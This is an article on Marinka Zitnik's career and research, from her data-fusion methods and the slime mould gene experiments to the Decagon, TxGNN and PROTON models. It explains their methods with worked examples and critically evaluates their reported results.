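# Marinka Zitnik: career and research from Ljubljana to Harvard

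## Education in Ljubljana and a dissertation on combining data sets

Marinka Zitnik (Žitnik in Slovenian) is a computer scientist who builds artificial intelligence for biology and medicine. She earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics in 2012 and a doctorate in computer science in 2015, both at the University of Ljubljana. She next became a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University with the computer scientist Jure Leskovec, according to MIT's 2018 profile, *Marinka Zitnik*. She then moved to Harvard, where she is now an associate professor of biomedical informatics, according to Harvard Medical School's *Marinka Zitnik*.

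Since her student years, Zitnik has worked on how to combine biological data sets that differ in form. What biologists know about a gene, a drug or a disease is scattered across many such data sets, and a model that could use them together might predict facts that nobody has yet recorded.

### Basic concepts

Biomedical informatics is the use of computing to store, connect and analyse biological and medical data, from measurements of single cells to hospital records. Much of this data concerns genes, the stretches of DNA that carry instructions for building proteins, and proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. Biologists often treat such data as a network. In a protein network, each node is a protein, and a link joins two proteins that interact. In a gene network, a link can mean, for example, that two genes tend to be active at the same time. A knowledge graph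 has several kinds of node and a label on every link, so one link can mean "this drug treats this disease" and another "this gene is involved in this disease".

A latent profile, or embedding, is a short list of numbers that represents a gene, drug or disease in a model. The numbers have no preset meaning. Training adjusts them until they reproduce the known facts as well as possible, and items with similar records end up with similar profiles. If a poorly studied gene has nearly the same profile as a gene that helps a cell deal with bacteria, a biologist has a reason to test it for the same role.

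### Training

In an interview with Pesheva (2024), *A Biomedical Researcher on AI's Promises and Pitfalls*, Zitnik said that as a student she was drawn to mathematics but also wanted to become a doctor. Early in college she designed an algorithm to find genes that help a species of slime mould kill bacteria. She called this her "first direct experience of the impact that computation can have on biomedicine".

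Žitnik took a joint degree run by the computer science faculty and the mathematics and physics faculty. The programme leaned towards theoretical computer science and discrete and computational mathematics, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Survey of Activities in 2012* (2013). The university counts her as the best student of both faculties, with the top grade of ten throughout, and awarded her a student Prešeren Prize for her undergraduate thesis. *Pristop matrične faktorizacije za gradnjo napovednih modelov iz heterogenih podatkovnih virov* (2012; "A matrix factorization approach to building predictive models from heterogeneous data sources") contained an early form of the method her doctorate is based on, and reported five newly predicted slime mould genes that a laboratory had confirmed.

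Blaž Zupan mentored her thesis and later supervised her doctorate. He was a professor of computer science in Ljubljana and a visiting professor at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, according to BC2's *Large-scale data fusion by collective matrix factorization*, a tutorial the two gave in Basel in 2015. The laboratories of Gad Shaulsky and Adam Kuspa at Baylor ran the slime mould experiments. Zitnik spent months there, and also at the University of Toronto, Imperial College London and Stanford. She developed many chapters of the dissertation during these visits, and in its acknowledgements she mentions her attempts to learn to pipette.

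Žitnik's dissertation, *Learning by Fusing Heterogeneous Data*, draws on ten papers. It applies related methods to gene function, drug toxicity, links between diseases and the survival of cancer patients, and its last part addresses which data sets to combine. The examiners were the computer scientist Igor Kononenko, the mathematician Peter Šemrl and, from outside Slovenia, Florian Markowetz of the Cancer Research UK Cambridge Institute. She defended the dissertation on 22 October 2015 and received the Jožef Stefan Golden Emblem for it. According to the Andrej Marušič Institute, the award goes to the most outstanding recent doctorates in Slovenia in the natural, mathematical, technical and life sciences. Sources differ on whether she also won a Google scholarship as a student. MIT lists a Google Anita Borg scholarship among her awards, while the University of Ljubljana names her as a finalist.

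### Data fusion by matrix factorization

Data fusion means learning one predictive model from several data sets that describe the same things in different ways. A biologist who wants to know what a gene does may have one table showing how active each gene is under various conditions, another showing which genes appear in which research articles, and a third listing the subject headings librarians gave to those articles. The third table contains no genes, but it is still relevant because it describes the articles they appear in.

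In *Data Fusion by Matrix Factorization*, Žitnik and Zupan (2013) distinguish three ways of handling such a collection. Early integration combines all the data into one table with a row per gene, which requires first converting the subject headings into properties of genes. Late integration trains a separate model on each data set, then combines the predictions. Their method is a form of intermediate integration, which leaves the tables as they are and fits a single model to all of them at once.

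Call the kinds of thing in the collection (genes, articles, headings) object types, and number them. The table R_ij has a row for each object of type i and a column for each object of type j. The method approximates it by a product of three smaller matrices:

R_ij ≈ G_i S_ij G_jᵀ

Each row of G_i is the latent profile of one object of type i, and likewise for G_j and type j. The raised T means that the rows of G_j become columns. The small matrix S_ij gives how strongly each component of a type-i profile is associated with each component of a type-j profile in this table. The predicted entry for gene p and article q, for example, is the profile of p multiplied by S_ij and then by the profile of q.

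Each table has its own S, but each object type has only one G. If genes appear in four tables, the same matrix of gene profiles must help reconstruct all four.

Some data relate objects of one type to each other, as a protein network does. These enter as constraint tables, written Θ, with a negative entry for two objects that ought to have similar profiles and a positive entry for two that ought not to. In the journal version of the paper, Žitnik and Zupan's *Data Fusion by Matrix Factorization*, the fitting procedure looks for the matrices that make the following sum as small as possible, with no negative numbers allowed in G:

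Σ ‖R_ij − G_i S_ij G_jᵀ‖² + Σ_t tr(Gᵀ Θ⁽ᵗ⁾ G)

The first part sums the squared errors of the entries in all the tables in the collection. In the second part, t indexes the constraint tables, and G without an index stands for all the profile matrices together. The trace, tr, multiplies the constraint entry for each pair of objects by the overlap (dot product) of their profiles, then sums over all pairs. A positive entry therefore penalizes overlap, and a negative one rewards it.

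Information passes between tables through the profiles they share. Gene profiles appear in the sum's error term for every table that includes genes, so changing them to fit the activity data better also changes the model's predictions about gene function. Headings affect genes indirectly, by shaping the profiles of articles, which in turn shape the profiles of genes. The method needs only an unbroken path of tables between the object types. If no table exists for a pair of types, the journal version leaves that pair out of the sum. Filling the gap with zeros would imply that no relations exist there and would distort the rest of the model.

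For example, suppose two tables share three genes and have two columns each. If the columns in each table have the profiles (1,0) and (0,1), a gene's predicted row is its own profile times the table's matrix. That matrix is S = diag(2,1) for the first table, with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and S′ = diag(1,3) for the second.

| Gene | Profile | Row in the first table | Row in the second table |
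|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0) | (2,0) | (1,0) |
| 2 | (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,3) |
| 3 | (1,1) | (2,1) | missing, predicted as (1,3) |

Nobody has measured gene 3 in the second table. In the first table its row is (2,1), and the only profile that gives (2,1) when multiplied by diag(2,1) is (1,1). Genes 1 and 2, which appear in both tables, determine that S′ is diag(1,3). Multiplying (1,1) by S′ gives (1,3) as the predicted row for gene 3 in the second table. If each table had its own gene profiles, the model would have no basis for predicting this row. The published method treats a gene that was absent from training in much the same way. It finds the non-negative profile that best fits the available data on the gene, then multiplies that profile by the other factors to make predictions.

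Real tables are noisy, and no exact solution exists. The algorithm starts from a rough guess at G, computes the best S for it, improves G with S held fixed, and repeats. Zitnik and Zupan prove that no step makes the sum larger. But the procedure can settle on a solution that is best only among nearby ones, and Zitnik's defence slides, *Learning by Fusing Heterogeneous Data* (2015), state that the global optimum is unknown. The usual remedy is to fit the model many times from different starting points. The 2013 experiments combined votes from 15 fitted models for each prediction.

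Those experiments concerned the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba with about 12,000 genes, only some 1,400 of which had experimentally established functions. Žitnik and Zupan combined eleven data sources to predict which of 148 functional labels apply to a gene, and tested the model on genes held out of training. They scored it by F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the true labels and assigns few false ones. On the thousand best-annotated genes, factorization scored 0.826, compared with 0.787 for multiple kernel learning, then the leading method of intermediate integration, and 0.767 for random forests (large collections of decision trees) trained on one merged table. On the whole genome, the scores were 0.831, 0.800 and 0.782.

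The lead over kernel learning is modest and varied by function. It was very large for chemotaxis, movement towards a chemical signal (0.981 against 0.794), and almost nothing for binding to the protein actin (0.676 against 0.664). The test was also easier than a search through a real genome, because the target table held as many negative examples as positive ones. When Žitnik and Zupan merged the separate tables and factorized them as a single large matrix, F1 on the thousand genes fell from 0.826 to 0.576. Random forests did far better than that on merged data, so merging does not badly hurt every method, but factorization depends heavily on knowing which kinds of things each block of numbers relates.

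### The slime mould genes

High scores on known labels do not prove that a model can find anything new. Žitnik, Nam and colleagues (2015) tested this in the laboratory in *Gene Prioritization by Compressive Data Fusion and Chaining*. *Dictyostelium* feeds on bacteria and responds differently to two large groups of them, Gram-negative and Gram-positive. Earlier genetic work suggested that it needs about one in a hundred of its genes, or roughly 120, to tell the groups apart. Biologists knew only a handful of these genes, and finding each new one took several months of work.

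The team started from four known genes whose mutants fail to grow on Gram-negative bacteria. They fused 14 data sets covering 10 object types, though only one data set dealt directly with the response to bacteria. Their program, Collage, adds a step called chaining to the factorization. For example, it multiplies the gene profiles by the S matrix between genes and articles, then by the S matrix between articles and subject headings. This describes each gene in terms of subject headings, although no table connects the two. The data allowed 15 such descriptions of every gene. Collage correlated each candidate gene with each of the four starting genes on all 15 descriptions, took medians of the 60 correlations, and ranked the whole genome by the result.

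For the laboratory test, the team needed amoebae in which the gene in question no longer worked, and they used only mutant strains that a public stock centre already held. They picked eight of the 30 highest-ranked genes with an available strain. Two of these, *pikA* and *pikB*, have overlapping functions, so the team used a single strain lacking both, which left seven strains to test. The researchers placed the amoebae on a lawn of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a Gram-negative bacterium, and watched how fast they ate it. All seven strains grew worse than normal amoebae. Four did as badly on the second day as the most severe mutant then available.

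The eight-out-of-eight result is not conclusive, because the team did not test strains that Collage had ranked low. Strains in the stock centre are not a random sample of genes. Žitnik and colleagues point out that the collection may be rich in genes for cell movement, since many laboratories use *Dictyostelium* to study movement, and an amoeba that moves poorly may well eat poorly. Seven hits in seven would happen by luck once in 128 tries if half of all stored strains had trouble with *Klebsiella*, and almost half the time if nine in ten did. Nobody knows the true share. The result also does not show how many of the other hundred or so genes the ranking missed.

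The four starting genes matter only for growth on Gram-negative bacteria. The team also tested the mutants on the Gram-positive *Bacillus subtilis*. The strain lacking *pikA* and *pikB* and the strain lacking *cf50-1* again grew very badly, so these three genes seem to be needed for feeding or growth in general. Five genes showed the same pattern as the starting genes.

Žitnik and colleagues also report that the confirmed genes dropped out of the top 30 when they left data sets out, which they take as a sign that the indirect data helped. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had chosen these genes for ranking high with all 14 data sets, and almost any change to the collection would tend to lower their rank. A check on the four starting genes avoids this problem. The team hid one gene at a time and had Collage look for it. Removing the data sets that do not mention genes also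 made these results worse, though four genes is a very small sample.

The computation took a few days and the growth tests a few more, whereas the team estimated that a conventional screen would have needed about a year to find eight genes. The short laboratory time depended on strains that others had already made. The most interesting result is the gene *acbA*, which biologists knew for its part in forming spores, a role that would not have made it an obvious candidate. Amoebae without it grow normally in a liquid medium free of bacteria, so general weakness does not explain their trouble with *Klebsiella*.

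## Postdoctoral work at Stanford on drug side effects

Zitnik's postdoctoral position at Stanford began after her doctorate in October 2015 and lasted until at least 2019. There she moved from factorizing tables to using graph neural networks, models that compute an embedding for each node of a network from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Leskovec's group was one of those developing these models, and Zitnik's work built on an influential design that he, William Hamilton and Rex Ying published in 2017.

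Leskovec was also an investigator at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a biomedical research institute in San Francisco that helped fund the work on side effects. MIT lists Zitnik as a member of the Biohub at Stanford. In 2018 MIT selected her for Rising Stars, a programme for early-career researchers in electrical engineering and computer science. That October she also received a prize from Information Society, an annual group of conferences in Ljubljana. Luštrek, Piltaver and Gams (2018), in *Proceedings of the 21st International Multiconference Information Society*, give its English name as the "award for current achievements"; the Slovenian name, *priznanje za dosežek leta*, means "recognition for the achievement of the year". Earlier winners of this prize, which is separate from the conference's Michie-Turing award for lifetime work, include Leskovec in 2012 and Zupan in 2016, according to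 Information Society's *Award "Donald Michie and Alan Turing" for Life Achievements*.

### Why drug pairs are hard to test

Many patients take several drugs at once, which doctors call polypharmacy. *What happens when you take a bunch of medications?* (Collins, 2018) reports that Americans over 65 often take five or more drugs and that some take as many as 20. Two drugs taken together can cause a side effect that neither causes alone. Clinical trials seldom reveal these effects because they are rare and the trials are fairly small.

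There are also too many pairs to test, since 5,000 drugs form about 12.5 million. Testing one new drug with every other drug would take "five thousand new experiments", Zitnik said in Stanford University's *Artificial intelligence helps Stanford computer scientists predict the side effects*. Collins explains that doctors discover most of these side effects by accident and record them in adverse-event reporting systems.

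Earlier programs, including one that Zitnik and Zupan published in 2016, gave each pair of drugs a single score for the likelihood or strength of an interaction. *Modeling Polypharmacy Side Effects with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zitnik, Agrawal and Leskovec, 2018) introduced Decagon, a model that estimates the probability of each of 964 side effects for every pair.

### The graph

Decagon uses a knowledge graph of 645 drugs and 19,085 human proteins. The graph has 715,612 links between proteins that physically interact and 18,596 links between a drug and a protein it targets. Another 4,651,131 links join two drugs, and each is labeled with a side effect. For example, one link records that the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and the cholesterol drug simvastatin together raise the risk of bradycardia, a slow heartbeat.

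The links between drugs come from TWOSIDES, a database that Tatonetti and colleagues built in 2012 from adverse-event reports by doctors, patients and drug companies. TWOSIDES lists a side effect for a pair of drugs if it is more common than expected from the effects of each drug alone. Zitnik and colleagues kept the side effects that occur in at least 500 pairs.

Patterns in these data shaped the design. More than 68% of the documented drug pairs have no target protein in common, so a model must follow links between proteins to relate the two drugs. More than half of the side effects occur in fewer than 3% of the pairs, which leaves little data for training a separate model on each. But side effects do not occur independently, so data on one can help predict another. For instance, pairs that cause high blood pressure also cause anxiety more often than expected by chance.

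### How Decagon computes an embedding

Each node starts with a list of numbers. For a drug, these record side effects it has when taken alone. A node without such features gets a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in a position reserved for that node. The first half of the model, the encoder, then updates every node from its neighbours:

h_i^(k+1) = φ( Σ_r Σ_{j ∈ N_r(i)} c_r^ij W_r^(k) h_j^(k) + c_r^i h_i^(k) )

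h_i^(k) is node i's list of numbers after k updates. The index r runs over the types of link, counting each side effect as a separate type, and N_r(i) is the set of nodes joined to i by links of type r. Training adjusts the matrix W_r, which transforms the numbers passed along links of type r. The last term carries over some of the node's own numbers, and φ replaces negative results with zero.

The factors c keep nodes with many links from dominating. For two neighbours, c_r^ij is 1 divided by the square root of the product of their numbers of type-r links. If a drug has nine targets and one of these proteins is the target of four drugs, the protein's message to the drug has a weight of 1/√(9 × 4), or 1/6.

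Decagon makes two updates, and the second produces the embedding z_i, a list of 32 numbers. The first update gives each drug information about its target proteins, and the second adds information about the proteins that interact with those targets. If drug A targets protein P, drug B targets protein Q, and P interacts with Q, then both drugs' embeddings draw on both proteins, even if the drugs share no target.

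### How Decagon scores a drug pair

The second half of the model, the decoder, gives drugs i and j a score for side effect r:

g(i, r, j) = z_iᵀ D_r R D_r z_j

The matrix R is the same for all side effects and describes how each component of one drug's embedding combines with each component of the other's. The diagonal matrix D_r holds one weight per component for side effect r. A sigmoid function then turns the score into a probability.

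For example, two drugs might have the embeddings (1,2) and (2,1), and R might have the rows (0,1) and (1,0). For a side effect with weights 1 and ½, the weighted embeddings are (1,1) and (2,½). The score is 1 × ½ + 1 × 2 = 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92. For another side effect with weights 1 and 0, the weighted embeddings are (1,0) and (2,0), which give a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5.

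Sharing R reduces the number of parameters. With embeddings of 32 numbers, R has 1,024 entries and each side effect adds 32 more, for a total of 31,872. A full matrix for every side effect would take 987,136. Sharing R can also improve predictions for rare side effects, because R is learned partly from data on common ones.

To train the model, Zitnik and colleagues paired each known link with a false one, made by replacing one drug with a random one. Training adjusted the encoder and decoder together to raise the probability of the real link and lower that of the false one.

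The decoder's formula resembles that of Zitnik's doctoral method. The main difference is that matrix factorization fitted each profile directly, while Decagon computes each embedding from the node's neighbourhood using learned matrices W_r. Training still sets some numbers directly for each node without features, because multiplying W_r by the node's one-hot vector picks out a single column.

### Test results

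For each side effect, Zitnik and colleagues trained on 80% of the drug pairs known to cause it, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 10%. They knew of no other method for this task, so they adapted four general ones. RESCAL and DEDICOM factorize a tensor, here a stack of drug-by-drug tables with one table per side effect. DeepWalk learns embeddings from random walks through a network. The fourth method uses decision trees to make predictions from the two drugs' protein targets and individual side effects.

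The table gives averages over the 964 side effects. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random true pair above a random false one. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is high when a model finds most true pairs with few false alarms. AP@50 measures precision among the 50 highest-ranked pairs.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | AP@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decagon | 0.872 | 0.832 | 0.803 |
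| Decision trees on drug features | 0.793 | 0.764 | 0.712 |
| DeepWalk | 0.761 | 0.737 | 0.658 |
| DEDICOM | 0.705 | 0.637 | 0.567 |
| RESCAL | 0.693 | 0.613 | 0.476 |

The gain of up to 69% reported in the paper's abstract is Decagon's lead over RESCAL on AP@50. Its lead over the strongest rival, the decision trees, is 13% on the same measure. DEDICOM has the same scoring formula as Decagon but no encoder, so its low scores suggest that computing embeddings from neighbours helps. But DEDICOM used only the links between drugs, while Decagon also had the protein data and the side effects of single drugs, so the difference in scores could come from the encoder, the extra data or both.

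The test was also easier than predicting the effects of a new combination. The team split the drug pairs separately for each side effect, so a pair whose link to nausea was hidden could still appear in the training data as linked to vomiting. The average pair in TWOSIDES has about 73 recorded side effects, so a model can often use many of them to predict a hidden one. Hiding every side effect of a pair, or every pair that includes a certain drug, would be closer to predicting the effects of a newly approved drug.

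Decagon did best on mumps, with an AUPRC of 0.964, and worst on bleeding, with 0.679. Zitnik and colleagues conclude that it does especially well on side effects with a strong molecular basis. Mumps, a viral infection, and perforated eardrum, which also ranks near the top, are odd examples of that. The high scores could also be due to how reports accumulate. A patient on 20 drugs accounts for 190 drug pairs, so a few reports of a rare condition might create a dense cluster of links that is easy to learn.

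### New predictions and their evidence

The team next ranked all combinations of a drug pair and a side effect, removed the known ones and searched the literature for evidence of the top ten. They reported finding it for five. The clearest example is muscle inflammation from taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, with amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug. The evidence is a case report of severe muscle breakdown, although its title also names a third drug, ticagrelor, as a suspect.

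Other citations are much weaker. The top prediction was sarcoma, a type of cancer, from taking pyrimethamine with aliskiren. Zitnik and colleagues cite a review of interactions with metformin, a different drug, and a diabetes trial of aliskiren that stopped because of kidney complications. For a breast disorder from taking tolcapone with pyrimethamine, they cite a study of how drugs like tolcapone reach the brain. That study involves breast cancer resistance protein, a transporter that pumps drugs out of cells, but it is not about breast disease. Five out of ten is therefore a generous count. The team argues that random combinations would be very unlikely to have such support, but showing this would require searching for evidence on low-ranked combinations and judging it by the same standard.

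A perfect test score would not establish that a drug pair causes a side effect, because the labels come from reports about people who took both drugs, and another illness or a third drug may have caused the effect. Training also treats random unlinked pairs as examples without the side effect, though some may cause it without anyone having reported it. The graph leaves out doses, which the team hoped to add. They propose Decagon as a way to choose which pairs pharmacologists should study first, and the evidence does not support relying on it for more than that.

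Other researchers have since built many models for the same task. *Fast Polypharmacy Side Effect Prediction Using Tensor Factorisation* (2024) uses the family of methods that scored lowest in Decagon's comparison. Zitnik's group at Harvard has also returned to drug combinations. Its model Madrigal predicts their clinical outcomes from preclinical data, according to Zitnik Lab's *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Methods*. Such data are available before a drug reaches patients, when there are no adverse-event reports to learn from.

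### GNNExplainer

Decagon doesn't explain its probabilities, so a pharmacologist cannot tell which proteins or other drugs led to a prediction. In *GNNExplainer*, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), including Zitnik and Leskovec, developed a general tool for this problem. For a given prediction by a graph neural network, GNNExplainer returns a small part of the graph and a few node features that influenced the prediction most. It gives every link in the node's neighbourhood a weight between 0 and 1, looks for weights that keep the prediction likely while keeping their sum small, and drops the weakest links. The team tested it on artificial networks in which small planted shapes, such as a five-node "house", determined the labels, so the correct explanation was known. GNNExplainer's accuracy was on average 17.1% higher than the alternatives'. In real molecules that cause mutations, it picked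 out chemical groups already known to cause them. For most real networks, the correct explanation is unknown, and even a faithful explanation shows only what the model used to make its prediction, which may differ from the biological cause. In *GANExplainer*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) judged that existing explainers were still inaccurate and reported up to 35% higher accuracy for theirs, again on artificial networks. Zitnik's group has since built GraphXAI, a tool for evaluating such explanations.

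## The Harvard post, honours and a model for drug repurposing

Zitnik joined Harvard Medical School as an assistant professor of biomedical informatics, probably in late 2019 or in 2020. The school's *Welcome Marinka Zitnik* is undated, but she was still at Stanford in 2019, and the list of former members of her Harvard lab begins in 2020. In 2020 she organised a national symposium for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) on finding existing drugs to use in future pandemics.

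Harvard promoted her to associate professor between late 2024 and mid-2025. On 31 October 2024, Borfitz (2024) still called her an assistant professor in *AI Points to Drug Repurposing Opportunities for Diseases Without Cures*. Harvard Medical School listed her as an associate professor by July 2025.

She has three other affiliations in and around Harvard. She is associate faculty at the Kempner Institute, which studies intelligence in brains and machines. Her group used the institute's computing cluster for TxGNN and PROTON, the two models described below. She is an associate member of the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, a centre for genomics and biomedical research, where colleagues supplied brain-cell data for PROTON. She is also affiliated with the Harvard Data Science Initiative, a university-wide programme that helped fund PROTON and supported one of her postdoctoral fellows.

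### The lab

In December 2026 the lab had 32 members, according to Zitnik Lab's *Group Members*: Zitnik, eleven postdoctoral fellows, ten doctoral students, eight research assistants, a research associate and a programme manager. The doctoral students came from programmes at Harvard, MIT and Oxford in fields including statistics, applied mathematics, chemistry, biology and electrical engineering.

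Eight former members have become assistant professors. Xiang Zhang went to the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, Chirag Agarwal to Virginia, Tianlong Chen to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, Wanxiang Shen to Zhejiang and Ying Yin to Pennsylvania. In 2026, Michelle Li left for Carnegie Mellon, Zhenglun Kong for Miami and Xiang Ling for East China Normal University.

### Therapeutics Data Commons

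Drug-discovery models are hard to compare when each team prepares its own data and chooses its own test. Zitnik co-founded Therapeutics Data Commons, a free collection of data sets and shared tests, to make such comparisons possible. *Therapeutics Data Commons* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with 66 data sets for 22 tasks. In some tasks, the model predicts a property of one molecule, such as whether it is toxic. In others, it makes a prediction about a pair, such as a drug and a protein it might bind, or designs a new molecule.

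The collection has 29 leaderboards. Each one fixes the training data, the test data and the score, so differences in results reflect the models and not how their makers prepared the data. Users can also choose how to split the data, which determines what a test measures. A random split is the easiest. A "cold-start" split excludes all data on certain drugs or proteins from training. Decagon, Zitnik's model of drug side effects, was not tested this way. A temporal split trains on older data and tests on newer data. One leaderboard splits patent data this way to measure how well models predict the binding of drugs to proteins.

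Huang and colleagues ran 21 methods on 24 of the benchmarks. Methods built on specialist knowledge often matched or beat the newest general ones, and even the best had trouble with data unlike their training data. The leaderboards compare predictions with existing measurements, so a high rank does not mean that a proposed drug will work in patients. Velez-Arce, Huang and colleagues (2024) released a successor to the collection, TDC-2.

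### Honours

Zitnik won the 2026 Overton Prize of the International Society for Computational Biology (ISCB). According to ISCB's *Overton Prize*, it goes each year to an early- or mid-career scientist, normally no more than ten years past the degree, who has made a significant contribution to the field. The prize commemorates G. Christian Overton, a bioinformatics researcher and ISCB board member who died in 2000. Earlier winners include David Baker, who later shared a Nobel Prize for protein design. On 16 July 2026, Zitnik gave the prizewinner's keynote about scientists working with AI.

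In 2024 she received an NSF CAREER award, which supports early-career faculty who show promise as researchers and role models. The award funds a project called "Geometric Deep Learning to Facilitate Algorithmic and Scientific Advances in Therapeutics". According to the Kempner Institute (2024), the project aims to learn from billions of observations of molecules and build search engines that find molecules suited to a given purpose. The grant also helped pay for TxGNN and PROTON.

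The US National Academy of Sciences made her a Kavli Fellow, a title it gives to young scientists selected for its Frontiers of Science symposia. Harvard Medical School gave her its Young Mentor Award in 2022.

According to the Zitnik Lab, she also has research awards from the drug companies Bayer, Roche and Sanofi and the technology companies Amazon and Google. Four of the five helped fund TxGNN. The awards are better evidence that industry is interested in her work than that scientists regard it highly.

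### Public role in Slovenia

Zitnik has been a guest on the podcast of Slovenia's president. *The Power of the Word*, from the Office of the President of Slovenia, describes her as the first Slovenian woman to hold a professorship at Harvard Medical School. It also reports that she led a study of educated young people who leave Slovenia for good. She led the study within ASEF, a foundation that connects Slovenian students and scholars at home and abroad. More educated Slovenians leave each year than return, and the study's main goal was to develop a model for evaluating the policies, programmes and incentives meant to bring them back.

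### TxGNN

Drug repurposing means finding a new disease that an existing drug can treat. It is usually faster and cheaper than developing a new drug, because researchers already know a lot about the drug's safety. About 30% of drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration later gain at least one more approved use, but most of these discoveries happen by chance. "We've tended to rely on luck and serendipity rather than on strategy," Zitnik said in the Harvard Gazette article *Using AI to repurpose existing drugs for treatment of rare diseases* (2024).

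Many earlier models look for drugs that resemble a disease's known treatments, which doesn't help if the disease has none. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (2024) introduced TxGNN for such diseases. The paper's joint first authors, Kexin Huang and Payal Chandak, had both been students in Zitnik's lab.

TxGNN learns from a knowledge graph with more than 120,000 nodes of ten types and about eight million links. The graph covers 17,080 diseases and 7,957 drugs, along with genes, symptoms, biological processes and other things that connect them. It records 9,388 indications (a drug treats a disease) and 30,675 contraindications (a drug is unsafe for people with a disease). The graph has no indications for 92% of the diseases.

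A graph neural network first computes an embedding h for every node. TxGNN trains on all types of link, then concentrates on those between drugs and diseases. For disease i, drug j and relation r, such as "indication", the predicted probability is

p(i, j, r) = σ( Σ_k h_ik w_rk h_jk )

Here k runs over the components of the embeddings, w_r holds one learned weight per component for relation r, and σ is the sigmoid function, as in Decagon.

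### How TxGNN borrows from similar diseases

A little-studied disease has few links, so its embedding contains little information. TxGNN improves it with the embeddings of similar diseases. The similarity sim(i, j) of two diseases is the number of neighbours they share in the graph, counting genes and proteins, symptoms, environmental exposures and related diseases. TxGNN finds the diseases most similar to disease i and averages their embeddings, weighted by similarity:

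h_i^sim = Σ_j sim(i, j) h_j / Σ_j sim(i, j)

It then mixes this average with the disease's own embedding:

new h_i = c h_i^sim + (1 − c) h_i

The number c lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the disease borrows, since a well-studied disease may not need to.

For example, suppose a rare disease with the embedding (1,1) shares six neighbours with disease A and two with disease B. If A has the embedding (4,0) and B has (0,4), the weighted average is ¾ × (4,0) + ¼ × (0,4) = (3,1). With c = ½, the new embedding is (2,1). Suppose also that a drug has the embedding (1,−1) and both indication weights are 1. The new disease embedding raises the sum from 0 to 1 and the probability from 0.5 to 0.73, because the drug is a good match for disease A.

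This works without a known treatment for the rare disease, but it needs some known biology or symptoms, because a disease with no recorded neighbours would have nothing to match.

### Tests against other models

Huang and colleagues compared TxGNN with eight other methods in three increasingly difficult kinds of test. The table shows TxGNN's relative gain in AUPRC over the best of the other methods.

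| What the team hid from training | Gain for indications | Gain for contraindications |
|---|---|---|
| Random drug–disease pairs | 4.3% | about equal |
| All drugs for randomly chosen diseases | 19.0% | 23.9% |
| All drugs for a whole disease area, and some other links | 25.7% on average (0.5% to 59.3%) | 18.7% on average (11.8% to 35.6%) |

The third test is the most informative. A model trained on data showing that a drug treats depression can easily predict that it also treats anxiety. Hiding all treatments for mental disorders prevents this. The team did the same for nine disease areas, and TxGNN performed best in all of them. The second-best model on indications was usually BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical articles. Some of those articles may mention the hidden treatments, which would have improved BioBERT's results.

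The paper's abstract gives larger gains, 49.2% for indications and 35.1% for contraindications. The Harvard Gazette called TxGNN "nearly 50 percent better, on average" at finding drug candidates. None of the averages in the detailed results is that high.

In a small extra test that came closer to real forecasting, the team checked where TxGNN ranked ten drugs that the FDA approved after the knowledge graph's cutoff date. Two ranked in the top 5% for their disease, or about the top 400 drugs, and the other eight ranked lower. A random ranking would do at least as well about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

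### Explanations

TxGNN also shows which links led to a prediction. Like GNNExplainer, its Explainer scores links from 0 to 1 and displays the important ones as paths from the disease to the drug. For instance, TxGNN suggested amyl nitrite for a rare genetic disease in which the body retains too much water. The path runs from the disease through the gene *AVPR2*, congestive heart failure (which also involves fluid retention) and the gene *NPR1* to the drug.

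These paths reflect how the model works. When the model used only the links that scored above 0.5, about 15% of the total, its AUPRC fell from 0.890 to 0.886, compared with 0.628 when it used only the other 85%.

It is less clear how much the paths help people. Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists judged 16 predictions, 12 of which were correct. With explanations, they were right 79% of the time instead of 54%, and took about 58 seconds per prediction instead of 18. But a person who agreed with all 16 predictions would have been right 75% of the time. The explanations may have made the experts more willing to agree without making them better at spotting errors.

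### Comparison with health records

Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug "off-label", for a disease it isn't approved to treat. Huang and colleagues used the records of 1.27 million adults in New York's Mount Sinai Health System to see whether TxGNN's new predictions match this practice. For 478 diseases and 1,290 drugs, they compared the odds of receiving a drug among patients with a given disease with the odds among patients with other diseases. The logarithm of the odds ratio averaged 2.26 for TxGNN's top new prediction and 2.92 for approved uses, compared with 1.09 for drug–disease pairs in general. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the odds ratios are roughly 10, 19 and 3.

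TxGNN's top choices are therefore drugs that people with the disease often take. That could be because doctors have found them useful, but patients may also take them for another illness that often accompanies the disease. Contraindicated drugs showed no such excess, so harmful side effects are an unlikely explanation, but the team acknowledges that other confounders may remain. The records also provide little evidence about very rare diseases, for which TxGNN would be most valuable.

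One of the team's own examples calls for caution. TxGNN's first choice for Wilson's disease was deferasirox, and the records showed a very strong association. As supporting evidence, the team cites that deferasirox may remove iron from the liver, but the metal that builds up in Wilson's disease is copper.

Huang and colleagues say that any predicted drug would need extensive screening for safety, efficacy and dose. They have made the tool free to use, and the lab is working with several rare disease foundations to look for treatments. Others have begun to extend the model. *CellAwareGNN* (2026) adds single-cell data to its knowledge graph.

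### PROTON

TxGNN was evaluated on existing data, but for PROTON, a model of brain diseases, Zitnik's group and its partners also tested a prediction in the laboratory. *Graph AI generates neurological hypotheses validated in molecular, organoid, and clinical systems* (Noori, Polonuer and colleagues, 2025) describes PROTON as a graph transformer with 578 million parameters. TxGNN averages the messages from neighbours joined by the same type of link, whereas a graph transformer learns how much weight to give each neighbour. PROTON's knowledge graph has 147,020 nodes and about 7.4 million links, and draws on data about gene activity in almost 3.8 million human brain cells.

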